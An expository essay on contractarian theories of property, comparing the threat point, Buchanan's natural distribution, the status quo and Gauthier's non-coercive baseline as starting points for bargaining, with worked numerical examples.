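# Where a social contract over property should start: existing holdings or a baseline free of coercion

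## What a baseline is and how it shapes an agreement about property

Contractarianism is a theory in moral and political philosophy which holds that a rule is legitimate if self-interested people would agree to it because each of them does better with the rule than without it. The theory goes back to Thomas Hobbes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* lists the philosophers David Gauthier and Jan Narveson and the economist James Buchanan as its leading modern exponents. A contractarian would justify the rule that a farmer must leave his neighbour's field alone by pointing out that both lose crops to raids and labour to guard duty, so both would accept a rule that ends the raiding. This argument does not appeal to God or natural rights, or assume that the neighbours care about each other.

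The parties to this agreement know who they are, how strong they are and what they hold. In John Rawls's rival theory, the parties choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", an imagined condition in which nobody knows his own talents, wealth or social position. The strong and the rich therefore cannot bargain for terms that favour them.

Without the veil, the terms of an agreement depend heavily on what each person would have without one, because someone who would do well anyway can hold out for better terms. Buchanan lets the parties begin from whatever holdings force has produced, and says later reforms must begin from the rights that exist at the time. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, excludes from the starting point anything a person has gained by taking advantage of others. These different starting points can lead the two contractarians to opposite conclusions about who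 should own what.

### The basic terms

A baseline is the position from which one measures each party's gain or loss from an agreement. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Housman (2025) gives a simple example in *The Bargaining Problem*, a classroom exercise in which two students have four minutes to agree on how to divide $10 and a bag of chocolate. If they fail, student A gets $4 and student B gets nothing, and this outcome is the disagreement point.

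The cooperative surplus, $6 in the exercise, is what the parties can produce together beyond the sum of what they have at the baseline. Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, describes it as the benefit of cooperation over what people could produce individually, without interacting. Measuring from what people could produce without interacting is already a choice of baseline. If two people would otherwise rob each other, their surplus is larger when measured from the robbery than from peaceful isolation.

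A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Self-interested parties will only sign an agreement that is a Pareto improvement on their disagreement point, since anyone who stood to lose would refuse. Student A, for example, will not take $3, because that is less than A would get without an agreement.

The baseline can differ from the disagreement point, although the two are the same in the classroom. Suppose a thief offers to sell a stolen bicycle back to its owner at half its value. If the talks fail, the thief keeps the bicycle. That outcome is the disagreement point, and compared with it the sale benefits both of them. The owner may prefer to use the day before the theft as the baseline. Compared with that, the sale leaves her worse off by half the bicycle's value.

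In ordinary commerce, the law determines where bargaining starts. If a car sale falls through, the seller keeps the car because he owns it. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) also treats ownership as settled before bargaining begins. Its two bargainers, Bill and Jack, start with separate goods. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. If they do not trade, each keeps his own goods. Nash also assumes that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so Jack cannot take the box without Bill's agreement.

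A theory that derives property rights from agreement cannot start by assuming them. If the theorist says that Bill begins with the box because it belongs to him, he has used a property right to explain property rights. Using any other moral rule to adjust the starting point raises the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a dilemma. If the contractarian needs prior moral norms to set up the bargain, it is unclear what the agreement adds. If he puts no constraints on the initial situation, the result may be a distribution that Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage". Buchanan is willing to accept a starting point shaped by force. Gauthier looks for a constraint that rational bargainers would have reason to accept without any prior commitment to morality.

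### The equal-split formula

Let S be the total that A and B can have if they cooperate, in units that they can divide and transfer freely. Let dA and dB be what A and B have at the baseline. The surplus is S − dA − dB. If each party gets his baseline amount plus half of the surplus, then:

A receives dA + (S − dA − dB)/2 = (S + dA − dB)/2

B receives dB + (S − dA − dB)/2 = (S + dB − dA)/2

In Housman's exercise A receives (10 + 4 − 0)/2 = $7 and B receives $3.

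The formula gives each party half of the total, plus or minus half of the difference between them at the baseline. Each unit of A's lead at the baseline therefore moves half a unit of the settlement from B to A. The agreement leaves the gap between them unchanged at $4. Lehning observes in *Right Constraints?* that the bargaining process in Gauthier's theory will transmit any unfairness in the initial position to the outcome, and the formula shows how much. Under the formula, A also gains as much in the settlement from making B one unit poorer at the baseline as from making himself one unit richer.

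Nash derived the equal split of the surplus from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, which Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, summarise as four. Rescaling a person's utility numbers should make no difference. The outcome should be efficient, meaning that no other available outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway should not change the result. Parties in symmetrical positions should get symmetrical results. The only solution that satisfies all four is the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. Bill and Jack do this by trading the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 on his utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60. When the parties have money or some other common medium of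 exchange, the rule simplifies to giving each the same profit. For example, an even split of a surplus of 10 has a product of 25, while a split of six and four has a product of 24.

Other well-known rules give the same answer in this case. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain he could have made. When the surplus is freely divisible, either party could gain at most all of it, so each gets half. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, places both rules in a broader class of "standard" solutions, all of which guarantee each party at least the midpoint when the frontier of possible agreements is a straight line.

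Gauthier's own rule is minimax relative concession. Each party first claims as much of the surplus as he could get, then gives up part of that claim. His relative concession is the share of his claim that he gives up, and the rule selects the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. If A and B each claim all of a ten-unit surplus, and A gets six units and B gets four, A has conceded 40 per cent and B 60 per cent. An even division lowers the larger concession to 50 per cent, and no other division does as well. Gauthier later replaced the bargaining framework with the principle of maximin proportionate gain, which makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. If the surplus is freely divisible, this principle also gives each party half.

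So for goods of this kind, Buchanan and Gauthier don't need to argue about the bargaining rule. Any difference in the results comes from dA and dB.

### The same two people from different starting points

To compare baselines, we can use an example from Buchanan's chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, which Econlib publishes online. Two people, A and B, live without law. After each has produced what he can, stolen what he can and defended the rest, A has 10 units of goods and B has 2. Buchanan calls this the natural distribution, a term he took from the economist Winston Bush. A and B then agree to disarm. They can now put the effort they had spent on attack and defence into production, and their holdings rise to 15 and 7. These four figures are Buchanan's. Other numbers for A and B are invented for illustration unless attributed to him.

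Buchanan's figures fit the formula. The total S is 22 and the surplus over the natural distribution is 10. A gets (22 + 10 − 2)/2 = 15, and B gets 7.

Suppose that B is the better farmer and A the better fighter. If neither preyed on the other and each kept what he produced, A would have 8 units and B would have 10. This direct-production position can serve as a baseline free of predation. The total available through cooperation is still 22, but the surplus is now only 4, because peace no longer counts as a gain to be shared. A gets (22 + 8 − 10)/2 = 10 and B gets 12. A receives five units less than he would from the natural distribution, which is half of the ten-unit change in his starting position relative to B, from eight ahead to two behind.

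Ten units is also what A had during the fighting. Compared with the natural distribution, the settlement of 10 and 12 gives B the whole benefit of peace and A none, so A has no positive reason to sign. Defenders of the no-predation baseline therefore cannot use it to predict what A would accept when he could go on stealing instead. They need a further argument for why A should bargain from that baseline.

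The conflict is sharper once an agreement is in force. Suppose A and B hold 15 and 7 under settled law, and a reform such as a shared irrigation channel would raise the total from 22 to 26. If they start from present holdings, they split the four new units equally and end up with 17 and 9. If they start from the no-predation baseline, A gets (26 + 8 − 10)/2 = 12 and B gets 14. A would refuse this division because he already has 15.

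Each proposal is a Pareto improvement from its own baseline. The division into 12 and 14 gives each party four units more than the 8 and 10 of the direct-production position, but only the division into 17 and 9 makes both better off than they are with their actual holdings. As long as A can veto the reform, he will not accept less than 15, so B can get at most 11 of the 26 units, not the 14 in the first division.

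The equal split is an idealisation. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that in standard models a more impatient or more risk-averse party gets a smaller share. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, object on more basic grounds: they see no reason why strength should determine the disagreement point but have no effect on how the parties divide the surplus. In their example, two siblings dispute an inheritance of ten euros. A fight would waste seven euros and leave the stronger sibling with two and the weaker with one. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both give them 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics instead have the siblings secure two and one by a partial agreement, then consider how a fight over the remaining seven would go, and repeat this until nothing is left to dispute. If the stronger sibling does twice as well at every stage, he ends up with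 two thirds of the money, about 6.67 euros. Similarly, if every further dispute between A and B would also go five to one, A would get about 18.3 of the 22 units instead of 15. The choice of baseline would then matter even more than the equal-split formula suggests.

### When the parties choose their threats

So far, the situation has determined the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without an agreement. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, quoted in Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), call this bargaining with fixed threats. In bargaining with variable threats, each side can choose a way to retaliate and commit itself to carrying it out if the talks fail. Nash's 1950 paper dealt with fixed threats, and his *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to variable threats.

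*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes the procedure in two stages. First, each player declares what he will do if negotiations break down, and the two declarations together set the disagreement point. Then the players coordinate on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that point. A disagreement point is called a threat point when it consists of the damage each party threatens to do.

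In the running example, suppose A announces that he will burn B's store if B refuses his terms. B would lose his last two units, and A would lose one unit through time away from his own work. Suppose also that B has no threat of his own that would narrow the gap. The threat point is then 9 and 0, so A gets (22 + 9 − 0)/2 = 15.5 and B gets 6.5. A gets more than he would have without the threat, even though his own fallback is worse, because the settlement depends on the difference between the two fallbacks, which has grown from eight to nine. A threat benefits the person making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than it hurts him. If A lost three units instead of one by burning the store, the threat point would be 7 and 0 and A would get only 14.5, so he would do better not to make the threat.

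When the parties can transfer payoffs freely, the general result has the same form as the equal-split formula. Let s be the largest available total, and let d be the lead over player 2 that player 1 can guarantee himself when each is trying only to come out ahead of the other. Player 1 then gets s/2 + d/2 and player 2 gets s/2 − d/2. Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which each player has two possible moves, and the four combinations give players 1 and 2 payoffs of 2 and 1, −1 and −2, −2 and −1, or 1 and 2, respectively. The set of payoffs is symmetrical, and neither player can guarantee himself more than zero. Surprisingly, the two don't share the maximum total of 3 equally. Player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1, because one of player 1's moves leaves him exactly one unit ahead whatever player 2 does. The amount a person can secure for himself is therefore a poor guide to his bargaining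 power if he can also choose to do harm.

All of this depends on B believing the threat. Once the talks have failed, A would rather have 10 than 9, so he has no reason to carry out the burning. Harsanyi, in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, explains that Nash's cooperative games allow both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less problematic when the same two players meet repeatedly and can make contracts than in Nash's one-shot setting. Irrevocable threats are a strong assumption for a contract that is supposed to create law, because no court yet exists to make A carry out his threat. He would need a reputation for doing so, or some device that takes the decision out of his hands.

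In a larger population, groups as well as individuals can make threats. Ray and Vohra (2024) treat coalitions' threats as limits on which settlements are acceptable, rather than subtracting them from payoffs as Nash does with the disagreement point. The arithmetic for A and B therefore does not apply directly to a whole society.

### Four candidates for the starting point

The example now contains four different baselines.

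| Baseline | What it describes | A and B at the baseline | Settlement if S = 22 | Settlement if S = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat point | The damage each threatens to do if talks fail | 9 and 0 | 15.5 and 6.5 | 17.5 and 8.5 |
| Natural distribution | The result of production, theft and defence without law | 10 and 2 | 15 and 7 | 17 and 9 |
| Status quo | The rights that the law recognises and enforces now | 15 and 7 | 15 and 7 | 17 and 9 |
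| Non-coercive baseline | Holdings without the gains from worsening others' positions | 8 and 10 | 10 and 12 | 12 and 14 |

The threat point and the natural distribution are easy to confuse because both involve force. At the natural distribution, A steals and fights only as far as he benefits directly. At the threat point, he is also prepared to do damage that brings him no direct benefit, because it affects the negotiations. Gauthier treats the two as separate proposals and rejects both. He attributes the threat point to Harsanyi and the natural distribution, the outcome of non-cooperative interaction, to Buchanan.

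The natural distribution and the status quo give identical settlements in the table, but only because the equal split has preserved the original gap of eight units. They give different settlements once the balance of strength changes. In Buchanan's example, A comes to believe, some time after the agreement, that a return to anarchy would now leave A and B with about six units each. An equal split of 22 from that natural distribution would give each of them 11, but the law still gives A 15 and B 7. While the law is working, people can observe the status quo but not the natural distribution, which Buchanan describes as lying "underneath" the existing order. In the Econlib chapter he defines the status quo as the whole set of rules and institutions existing at a given time, including membership of the political community and its procedures for collective decisions as well as private holdings.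 History is not part of the definition, so rights that began in conquest belong to the status quo if the state enforces them today.

The non-coercive baseline is the only one of the four that requires a judgement about how people came by what they have. Gauthier bases that judgement on a rule he calls the proviso, which forbids bettering oneself by worsening the situation of others. The running example uses the direct-production position as the non-coercive baseline, which is valid only if neither party got his land by driving the other off it. If A drove B off what is now A's best field last year, part of A's 8 units is a gain from coercion, and his non-coercive baseline is lower than 8.

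## How Buchanan derives property from a struggle without law

Buchanan explains where the natural distribution comes from in *Constitutional Contract*, the fourth chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He wants to show that self-interested people who are unequal from the start would still agree on rules of property. He thinks contract theories that assume natural equality are easy to refute because people are plainly unequal. His argument would also hold for equals, but does not depend on equality. He offers it as an "as if" model of how rights could arise and does not claim that any society began this way.

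Buchanan developed the argument with other economists at the Center for Study of Public Choice in Virginia. Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, credit Winston Bush with starting the group's weekly workshops on anarchy in 1972. Bush's paper from that year, *Individual Welfare in Anarchy*, models two people who can either respect each other's property or prey on it. Bush and Lawrence Mayer extended the model to many people in 1974, and in 1976 Okuguchi examined whether its equilibrium would be stable. Buchanan's workshop paper treats the creation of property rights as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated.

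### Two people on one island

Buchanan begins with two people on separate islands. He gives them no goods to start with, because that would assume the property rights he is trying to derive. Each person has a utility function, which describes how much effort he would trade for how much food, and a production function, which describes how much food he can get for each amount of effort in his surroundings. Neither needs rights, because nobody else is there to interfere with him.

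Buchanan then puts both people on the same island. They now compete for the same natural resources, so each gets less for his effort. Each can also raid the other's food store, which may be easier than producing food himself, so anyone who stores food has to hide and guard it. Someone who is good at farming may not be good at stealing, and people also differ in how much they mind fighting.

Buchanan imagines two islanders who at first leave each other's food alone. One spends six units of effort to get ten units of bananas, and the other spends five to get twelve. This peace is unstable because each could gain by taking the other's unguarded food.

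A reaction curve gives one person's best level of attack and defence for each level the other might choose. To take invented figures, suppose that A does best with three hours a day of raiding and guarding if B does none, and adds half an hour for every hour B spends. B does best with one hour if A does none, and adds a quarter of an hour for every hour A spends:

A's hours = 3 + (B's hours)/2

B's hours = 1 + (A's hours)/4

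Starting from peace, A increases his hours to three. B responds with 1.75, A then goes to about 3.9, and B to just under two. The adjustments shrink until A spends four hours and B spends two, where the curves cross. At that point neither can gain by changing his own hours while the other's stay the same. This equilibrium is the natural distribution, and it leaves A with 10 units of goods and B with 2.

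Buchanan says that people cannot reach the natural distribution by contract. To negotiate, each side needs to know what it would have without an agreement, and nobody knows this until the struggle has settled down. The natural distribution also contains no rights. B leaves A's 10 units alone because he has found that he would lose more than he gained by trying again to take them, not because he accepts that they belong to A. But each person can now predict fairly closely what he will end up with, which gives him a position to bargain from. Buchanan therefore says that "something akin to 'property'" has emerged from the situation, and he doesn't call it chaos.

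The prediction assumes that people will steal whenever it pays. Buchanan notes that if something in human nature inhibits theft, the natural distribution is the same as the peaceful starting point. The workshop group had little evidence about whether people behave as it assumed. According to Mises Daily's *Can the State Improve a Hobbesian World?*, Thomas Hogarty based his empirical case on brown rats that bite each other, the boys in the novel *Lord of the Flies* and a prison camp in the American Civil War. Virgil Storr later objected that a novel is poor evidence about human behaviour, and that an overcrowded camp whose supplies a government controls is hardly anarchy. Buchanan wrote in 2004 that the group had perhaps been too ready to think its behavioural assumptions had an empirical basis.

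### The agreement to disarm

At the natural distribution, neither person will cut back on fighting by himself, but both can gain by cutting back together. Each has already chosen the amount of fighting that suits him best, so a very small reduction in his own fighting barely harms him, while an equally small reduction by the other person clearly benefits him. Let a and b be the hours that A and B spend fighting, and let u be A's utility. At the natural distribution, ∂u/∂a = 0 because a is already at its best level for A, and ∂u/∂b is negative because B's fighting hurts A. If both cut back slightly, A's gain is therefore about (∂u/∂b) × (change in b), which is positive because b falls. The same reasoning applies to B.

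Buchanan shows this on a graph with one person's fighting effort on each axis. The outcomes that both people prefer to the natural distribution form a lens-shaped region, and in all of them both fight less. The disarmament contract is an agreement to move to a point inside this region.

Under the contract, A gives up some raiding and guarding because B does too. At this stage, neither has to accept that the other is entitled to what he holds. Buchanan still calls the result "law" of a sort, because both have accepted limits on what they may do.

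Small mutual cuts benefit both people, but complete disarmament may not. In the running example, ending all predation would leave A with the 8 units he can produce himself, two fewer than he has now.

### Why keeping what one produces has no special standing

The direct-production position is central to the natural-law tradition. The philosopher John Locke argued that a person who works on what nature provides acquires a right to the product. For Buchanan, however, this position is one of many possible settlements. For him, only the natural distribution is distinctive before any contract, because it is where people end up when nobody has agreed to anything.

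People may still settle on direct production if both gain from it. Suppose that the natural distribution were 6 for A and 4 for B, instead of 10 and 2. Direct production would give them 8 and 10, so both would have a reason to agree. Other terms might suit them both even better, but a ban on all theft is simple enough for two hostile neighbours to agree on without long negotiations over how many raids each may make. Buchanan draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that people who cannot communicate well tend to converge on a conspicuous solution they all know. A law of property much like Locke's could then emerge because it is easy to agree on, without any prior right to the fruits of one's labour.

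This route is unavailable when one person does better in the struggle than he would from his own work. Buchanan suspects that the traditional emphasis on direct production rests on an unstated assumption that people are naturally equal. If they differ widely in talent or in the quality of their surroundings, the less productive person may prefer to go on stealing. The same can happen when only one person has moral scruples about stealing. If B refuses on principle to raid A, his restraint can worsen his own position at the natural distribution and improve A's, which then weakens B's bargaining position.

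### Paying the predator

Peace would reduce A's holdings by 2 units, so he will not respect B's property without payment. It would raise B's holdings from 2 units to 10. If B pays A an amount T, A will have 8 + T units under peace and B will have 10 − T. A gains if T is more than 2, and B gains if T is less than 8, so any payment between 2 and 8 units will secure an agreement.

If A and B split the gain from peace equally, B gives A 5 units, leaving A with 13 and B with 5. Their total is then 18 of the 22 units available through cooperation. If trade and joint projects later add the other 4, and they share those equally too, they reach the familiar 15 and 7.

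Buchanan's diagram of this case reverses the labels, so A is the better producer and B is the predator. A can get some goods without effort, while B faces much worse prospects. B steals, and A finds that resistance isn't worthwhile, so he goes on working and part of his work supports B. Because A devotes nothing to defence, he can't offer to stop fighting in exchange for B's restraint and has to offer goods or productive resources instead. With a large enough transfer, B is better off producing for himself than he was stealing, and A is also better off than before. Both can then agree to respect what the other produces. Buchanan measures these gains in utility, which accounts for effort as well as goods, whereas the running example counts only goods.

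Barbosa, Jovanovic and Spiegel (1992), in *An Optimal Constitution in a Stochastic Environment*, give the argument a general form. They write the two parties' costs of conflict as c − e and c + e, where c is the average cost and e is the first party's advantage in fighting. Conflict costs A minus 2, since he gains two units from it, and costs B 8, so c is 3 and e is 5. Their condition for a stable agreement then implies:

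e − c < payment from B to A < e + c

This gives the same range of 2 to 8. Whenever e is larger than c, the stronger party profits from conflict and will want to be paid to stop fighting.

If the 10 units are A's yearly income from predation, a single delivery of 5 units of grain will satisfy him for only one year. B would have to deliver the same amount every year or hand over land that yields as much. Buchanan allows for transfers of either goods or endowments, the resources that produce goods.

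He also says that political rules can substitute for a transfer. Someone who gains little from disarmament might still sign if the contract funded public services through a progressive income tax and he expected to earn less than average or use the services more. On this account, the poor have no ethical claim to a share of others' wealth, but they may have a claim as members of a community whose contract provides for it. The rich can expect others to respect their property only as part of the same contract, including its taxes.

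Lemieux (2014), in *Something Troubling in James Buchanan's Theory*, calls Buchanan's remarks on these transfers "intriguing or troubling". A payment to a predator looks much like protection money. Buchanan could reply that B is better off with 5 units than with 2, and that no rights exist yet for A to violate. But this reply works only if the bargain starts from the natural distribution. If the baseline is direct production, B has lost half of what he made.

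### The slave contract

Buchanan also considers cases in which some people could kill the others and take the whole territory. The strong may prefer to leave the weak alive, let them produce and then seize nearly everything. The disarmament contract, he says, may then resemble a contract of slavery. The weak agree to work for the strong and in return keep more than bare subsistence, which may be more than they could secure under anarchy. Both sides gain because they put fewer resources into attack and defence.

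Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak person produces 6 units while hiding from raids. A strong person takes 5 of them but uses effort worth 2 units on raiding, which leaves him with a net gain of 3. Under the contract, the weak person produces 8 units, keeps 2 and hands over 6. The strong person's gain rises from 3 to 6, and the weak person's share rises from 1 to 2. The contract is a Pareto improvement on the natural distribution, although the weak person would have all 8 units if the strong one left him alone.

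Buchanan concedes that this may seem a "somewhat tortuous interpretation" of slavery, and says he includes it to make the framework fully general. He says his aim throughout the chapter is to explain how rights could emerge, and warns that the temptation to slip into moral judgement is very strong in such discussions. He claims only that his approach is less normative than one that presumes equality. So when he shows that a slave might accept certain terms, he doesn't mean to approve of them. Gauthier later argued that the slaves would have no reason to keep such a bargain once the coercion behind it had ended. Buchanan discusses the abolition of slavery when he turns to the reform of existing rights.

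### Why the agreement needs an enforcer

Once A and B have agreed to respect each other's property, each would like to break the agreement while the other keeps it. In Buchanan's own illustration, A can gain three units of utility by cheating alone, and B can gain four. Applied to the settlement of 13 and 5, with invented figures for the person who is cheated, this gives:

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
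|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 13 and 5 | 6 and 9 |
| A breaks it | 16 and 1 | 10 and 2 |

Whatever the other does, each does better by cheating. If both cheat, they are back at the natural distribution.

Buchanan nevertheless thinks that two people may keep the agreement without outside help. If A cheats, B is left with 1 unit and can get 2 by fighting back, so A should expect retaliation. If the figures are for one season and B retaliates from the second season onward, A gets 16 and then 10, a total of 26, which is the same as he would get by keeping the agreement for two seasons. After the third season he is three units behind. B would also be behind by the third season if he were the one who cheated. But the threat of retaliation does not deter someone who cares only about the present season.

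In a large group even this check disappears, because each person reasons that his own conduct will not affect what most of the others do. Buchanan imagines a community of a hundred in which B steals from A. If A takes revenge himself, and everyone else with a grievance does the same, the community slides back towards anarchy. The other 98 have no direct interest in punishing B. They benefit from general security, but each does so whether or not he helps to provide it, so they are likely to leave the job to someone else. Buchanan's solution is for everyone to agree, as part of the original contract, to hire an outside enforcer to punish every violation. He adds that enforcement costs rise faster than group size, so he expects contracts to begin within small groups, which then make agreements with each other.

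Other economists are less sure that large groups need a state. Powell and Stringham point to Michael Taylor, who modelled anarchy in 1976 as a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players. He found that people can sustain cooperation if each cooperates on condition that others do and the long-run benefits outweigh the immediate gains from cheating. *From Jungle to Civilized Economy* (Schwarz 2019) describes a model in which bargaining under anarchy produces stable but inefficient starting holdings for a market economy, with no social contract or regulator. Gordon Tullock, another member of the Virginia group, replied to such arguments that private enforcement has always operated where a state already existed. The damage to reputation that may ruin a dishonest merchant will not stop an armed gang.

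Buchanan compares the state as enforcer, which he calls the "protective state", to a referee whom two boys appoint before a game of marbles. The boys decide how to divide the marbles and what the rules are, and the referee only enforces what they agreed. The protective state should likewise establish whether someone has broken the agreement and impose the penalty. He says that ideally people could programme this mechanically in advance. He separates it from the "productive state", through which people decide what public services to provide and how to pay for them. A judge who redefines rights is legislating, which Buchanan regards as a breach of the judge's own contract.

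Buchanan writes that the law to enforce is the one specified in the initial contract, "whatever this might be", and that a court "steps beyond the bounds of propriety" if it tries to redefine individual rights. Under the slave contract, the court would therefore have to return a runaway to his master. Buchanan can explain that contract without approving of it, but when he gives the court this duty, he is making a claim about what it ought to do.

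Another problem is who restrains the enforcer. Benjamin Powell argues in Stringham's collection *Anarchy, State and Public Choice* (2005) that if people cheat whenever it pays, those who run the government will do so too, and a state can solve the prisoner's dilemma only if it somehow stands outside human society. Buchanan acknowledges that he sees no obvious and effective way to constrain the enforcer, and he agrees with Hobbes that people who hire one surrender their independence.

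### Whether a settlement can last once government can redistribute

Even an honest enforcer might not preserve the original settlement. People may agree on a set of property rights in one period, but those dissatisfied with the results have an incentive to use government to rearrange them in the next. Buchanan and Bush made this point in *Political Constraints on Contractual Redistribution* (1974), which Edward Stringham, a former student of Buchanan's, summarises in Liberty Matters' *James Buchanan and the Economics of Anarchy*. Stringham concludes that property may be insecure under government as well as under anarchy, and asks how much government improves on anarchy.

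Buchanan offers a partial answer in *Postconstitutional Contract*, the third chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*. A person who accepts membership of a community that decides by majority vote also accepts that the vote may go against him. He cannot consistently claim that a tax violates his rights if the constitution authorised it. But if the majority's power is unlimited, his nominal holdings are worth less to him than they seem.

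Suppose A and B are now two groups holding 15 and 7 units. Each has an even chance of controlling the government. B would use that control to take 4 units from A, while A would leave holdings as they are, so their holdings are worth 13 and 9 on average. If each group also spends one unit on the political contest, they are left with 12 and 8. Both would do better if the original contract divided the units 13 and 9 and banned further redistribution. Buchanan argues in this way that the group with more should accept smaller nominal holdings in return for limits on government, and that the other group should want those limits too if it gets a larger share at the start. But the limits need an enforcer, and the obvious candidate is the government they restrain.

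A settlement can also fail because circumstances change. Barbosa and colleagues study a constitution that gives each party a fixed share of total output while harvests and fighting ability vary. In the running example, the division of 13 and 5 gives A 13/18 of the total. If B's harvest rises from 10 to 15 and the losses from conflict stay the same, the total is 23 and A is due about 16.6 units. Since A produces only 8, B has to give him 8.6. B would lose only 8 through conflict, so his larger harvest gives him a reason to break the agreement.

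Barbosa and colleagues find more generally that the rich are more likely to defect than the poor, and that agreements between equals are easier to sustain. Their cross-country data fit the prediction that income inequality rises when constitutions break down, although the sample is small. Unlike Buchanan's chapter, their model has the constitution's designers choose the shares without knowing which party they will be. A constitution that adjusted the shares to every change in output and strength could prevent all defections in the model, because some division always leaves both parties better off than conflict. They think real constitutions cannot do this, because nobody can foresee every contingency and amendments take time and effort to negotiate.

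## Why Buchanan says reform must start from existing rights, and the test of slavery

Buchanan's disarmament contract binds the people who agree to it, but nobody alive today took part in one. His chapter on the status quo, published by Econlib, begins with this problem. A man who agreed to a contract may feel bound by it even if the terms later seem unfair, but his son never agreed to it, and in most societies the father didn't either. Buchanan therefore needs another reason for people to respect existing rights, and a rule for changing them. His rule is that legitimate change starts from those rights and requires the agreement of the people who hold them.

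### From "we start from here" to a requirement of consent

The argument for this rule has four premises:

1. Only the status quo exists. Every alternative set of rights is imaginary.
2. Any change has to start from the status quo.
3. If others may alter a right without its holder's consent, it was never a basic right.
4. Anyone who imposes a change needs the authority to do so, and no contract has given it to him.

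Only one set of rules is in force at a time, but people may disagree about what it contains. Buchanan describes the status quo as all the expectations people share about what each of them may do. If two farmers both expect to use the same strip of riverbank, they have no shared expectation to start from. Buchanan leaves such disputes to the courts. He insists that settling an unclear case is different from redefining a clear right, but the losing farmer still has to accept a boundary he never agreed to.

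The status quo also includes voting rights. In *Beyond Pragmatism*, the tenth chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan says that a poor man's vote lets him claim part of the rich man's nominal wealth. The starting point therefore includes both existing property and the taxes that voters may impose on it.

It is hard to deny that change has to start from the status quo, but very little follows from this. The thief in the earlier example has the bicycle in his shed, so any plan to return it starts with getting it out of the shed. This doesn't show that the thief must agree or be paid. Buchanan could reply that the owner's title is part of the status quo, so a court that returns the bicycle changes nobody's rights. But suppose the law gives ownership to anyone who has kept a bicycle for a day. A reformer could try to repeal that law by unanimous agreement, by majority vote or by decree.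 All three methods start from the status quo, so Buchanan has to rely on his premises about basic rights and authority to show that present holders must consent or are owed compensation.

Buchanan illustrates basic rights with a man who believes he owns ten units of some resource, until an outside power takes five of them. If the power was entitled to take them, Buchanan says, the man never owned ten units in a constitutional sense and only held them subject to interference. Buchanan accepts that governments often change rights by force, and he calls this a violation of the constitutional contract. A basic right, then, is one that nobody is entitled to alter without consent, even if somebody has the power to do so.

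This definition is coherent, but it does not identify which rights are basic. Most constitutions can be amended by less than unanimous agreement. Under such a constitution, a landowner's title is not basic in Buchanan's sense, and a properly passed amendment could remove it without violating the contract. Buchanan resists this result, arguing that if the state may redefine any right, then only the state has rights and everyone else lives under a continuing slave contract. That might be a good reason to want a constitution that protects property more firmly, but it is not evidence that the existing one does.

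Buchanan's strongest question is who will impose the change, and what original contract gave them the right. A reformer who wants to give half of A's field to B may have no good answer. But A may not have one either, if B never agreed that the field was A's. Buchanan concedes there may have been no original contract. If there was none, officials who keep B out of the field have no more contractual authority than those who would divide it.

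Petach's *Whose State and Whose Economy?* reconstructs a related dispute between Buchanan and the economist Warren Samuels, which began with *Miller v. Schoene*, a 1928 US Supreme Court case. Red cedars can carry a fungus that does them no harm but damages the leaves and fruit of apple trees. A 1914 Virginia law let the state entomologist destroy infected cedars near an orchard without compensating their owners. Some of the owners sued and lost. The Court reasoned that doing nothing while the orchards suffered would also have been a choice by the state. Samuels concluded that unanimity cannot guide a government when neither action nor inaction would receive everyone's consent.

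Buchanan answered that Samuels had overlooked a possible bargain between the growers and the cedar owners, and that the lack of fair compensation broke the unanimity principle. He also warned that if the state keeps redefining rights, nobody has an incentive to organise trades. This is a serious practical point, since an orchard owner won't pay for a right that the legislature may cancel next year. But Buchanan's answer assumes that the cedar owners had a right to keep trees that infected their neighbours' orchards. If the growers had a right to be free of the fungus, the cedar owners should have been paying them, so both sides could claim to be starting from existing rights.

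Buchanan's deeper reason for requiring consent is that he doubts there is any other way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, traces this doubt to Buchanan's belief that values are subjective. He compares them to a preference for a white house over a red one, which is neither true nor false. Without an outside standard, an observer can know that a reform makes everyone better off only if everyone accepts it.

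Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, defend Buchanan on this ground. They separate two complaints that critics tend to treat as one. The first is that a demanding voting rule treats the alternatives unequally. Suppose five people vote under a two-thirds rule, and three of them want to replace the status quo. The status quo survives with two supporters, but its replacement needs four. The second complaint is that the rule treats people unequally, because the two who prefer the status quo can impose their preference on the other three. Munger and Vanberg call this a serious challenge, but say that critics who reject the status quo's special position must supply their own "measuring stick" for legitimacy.

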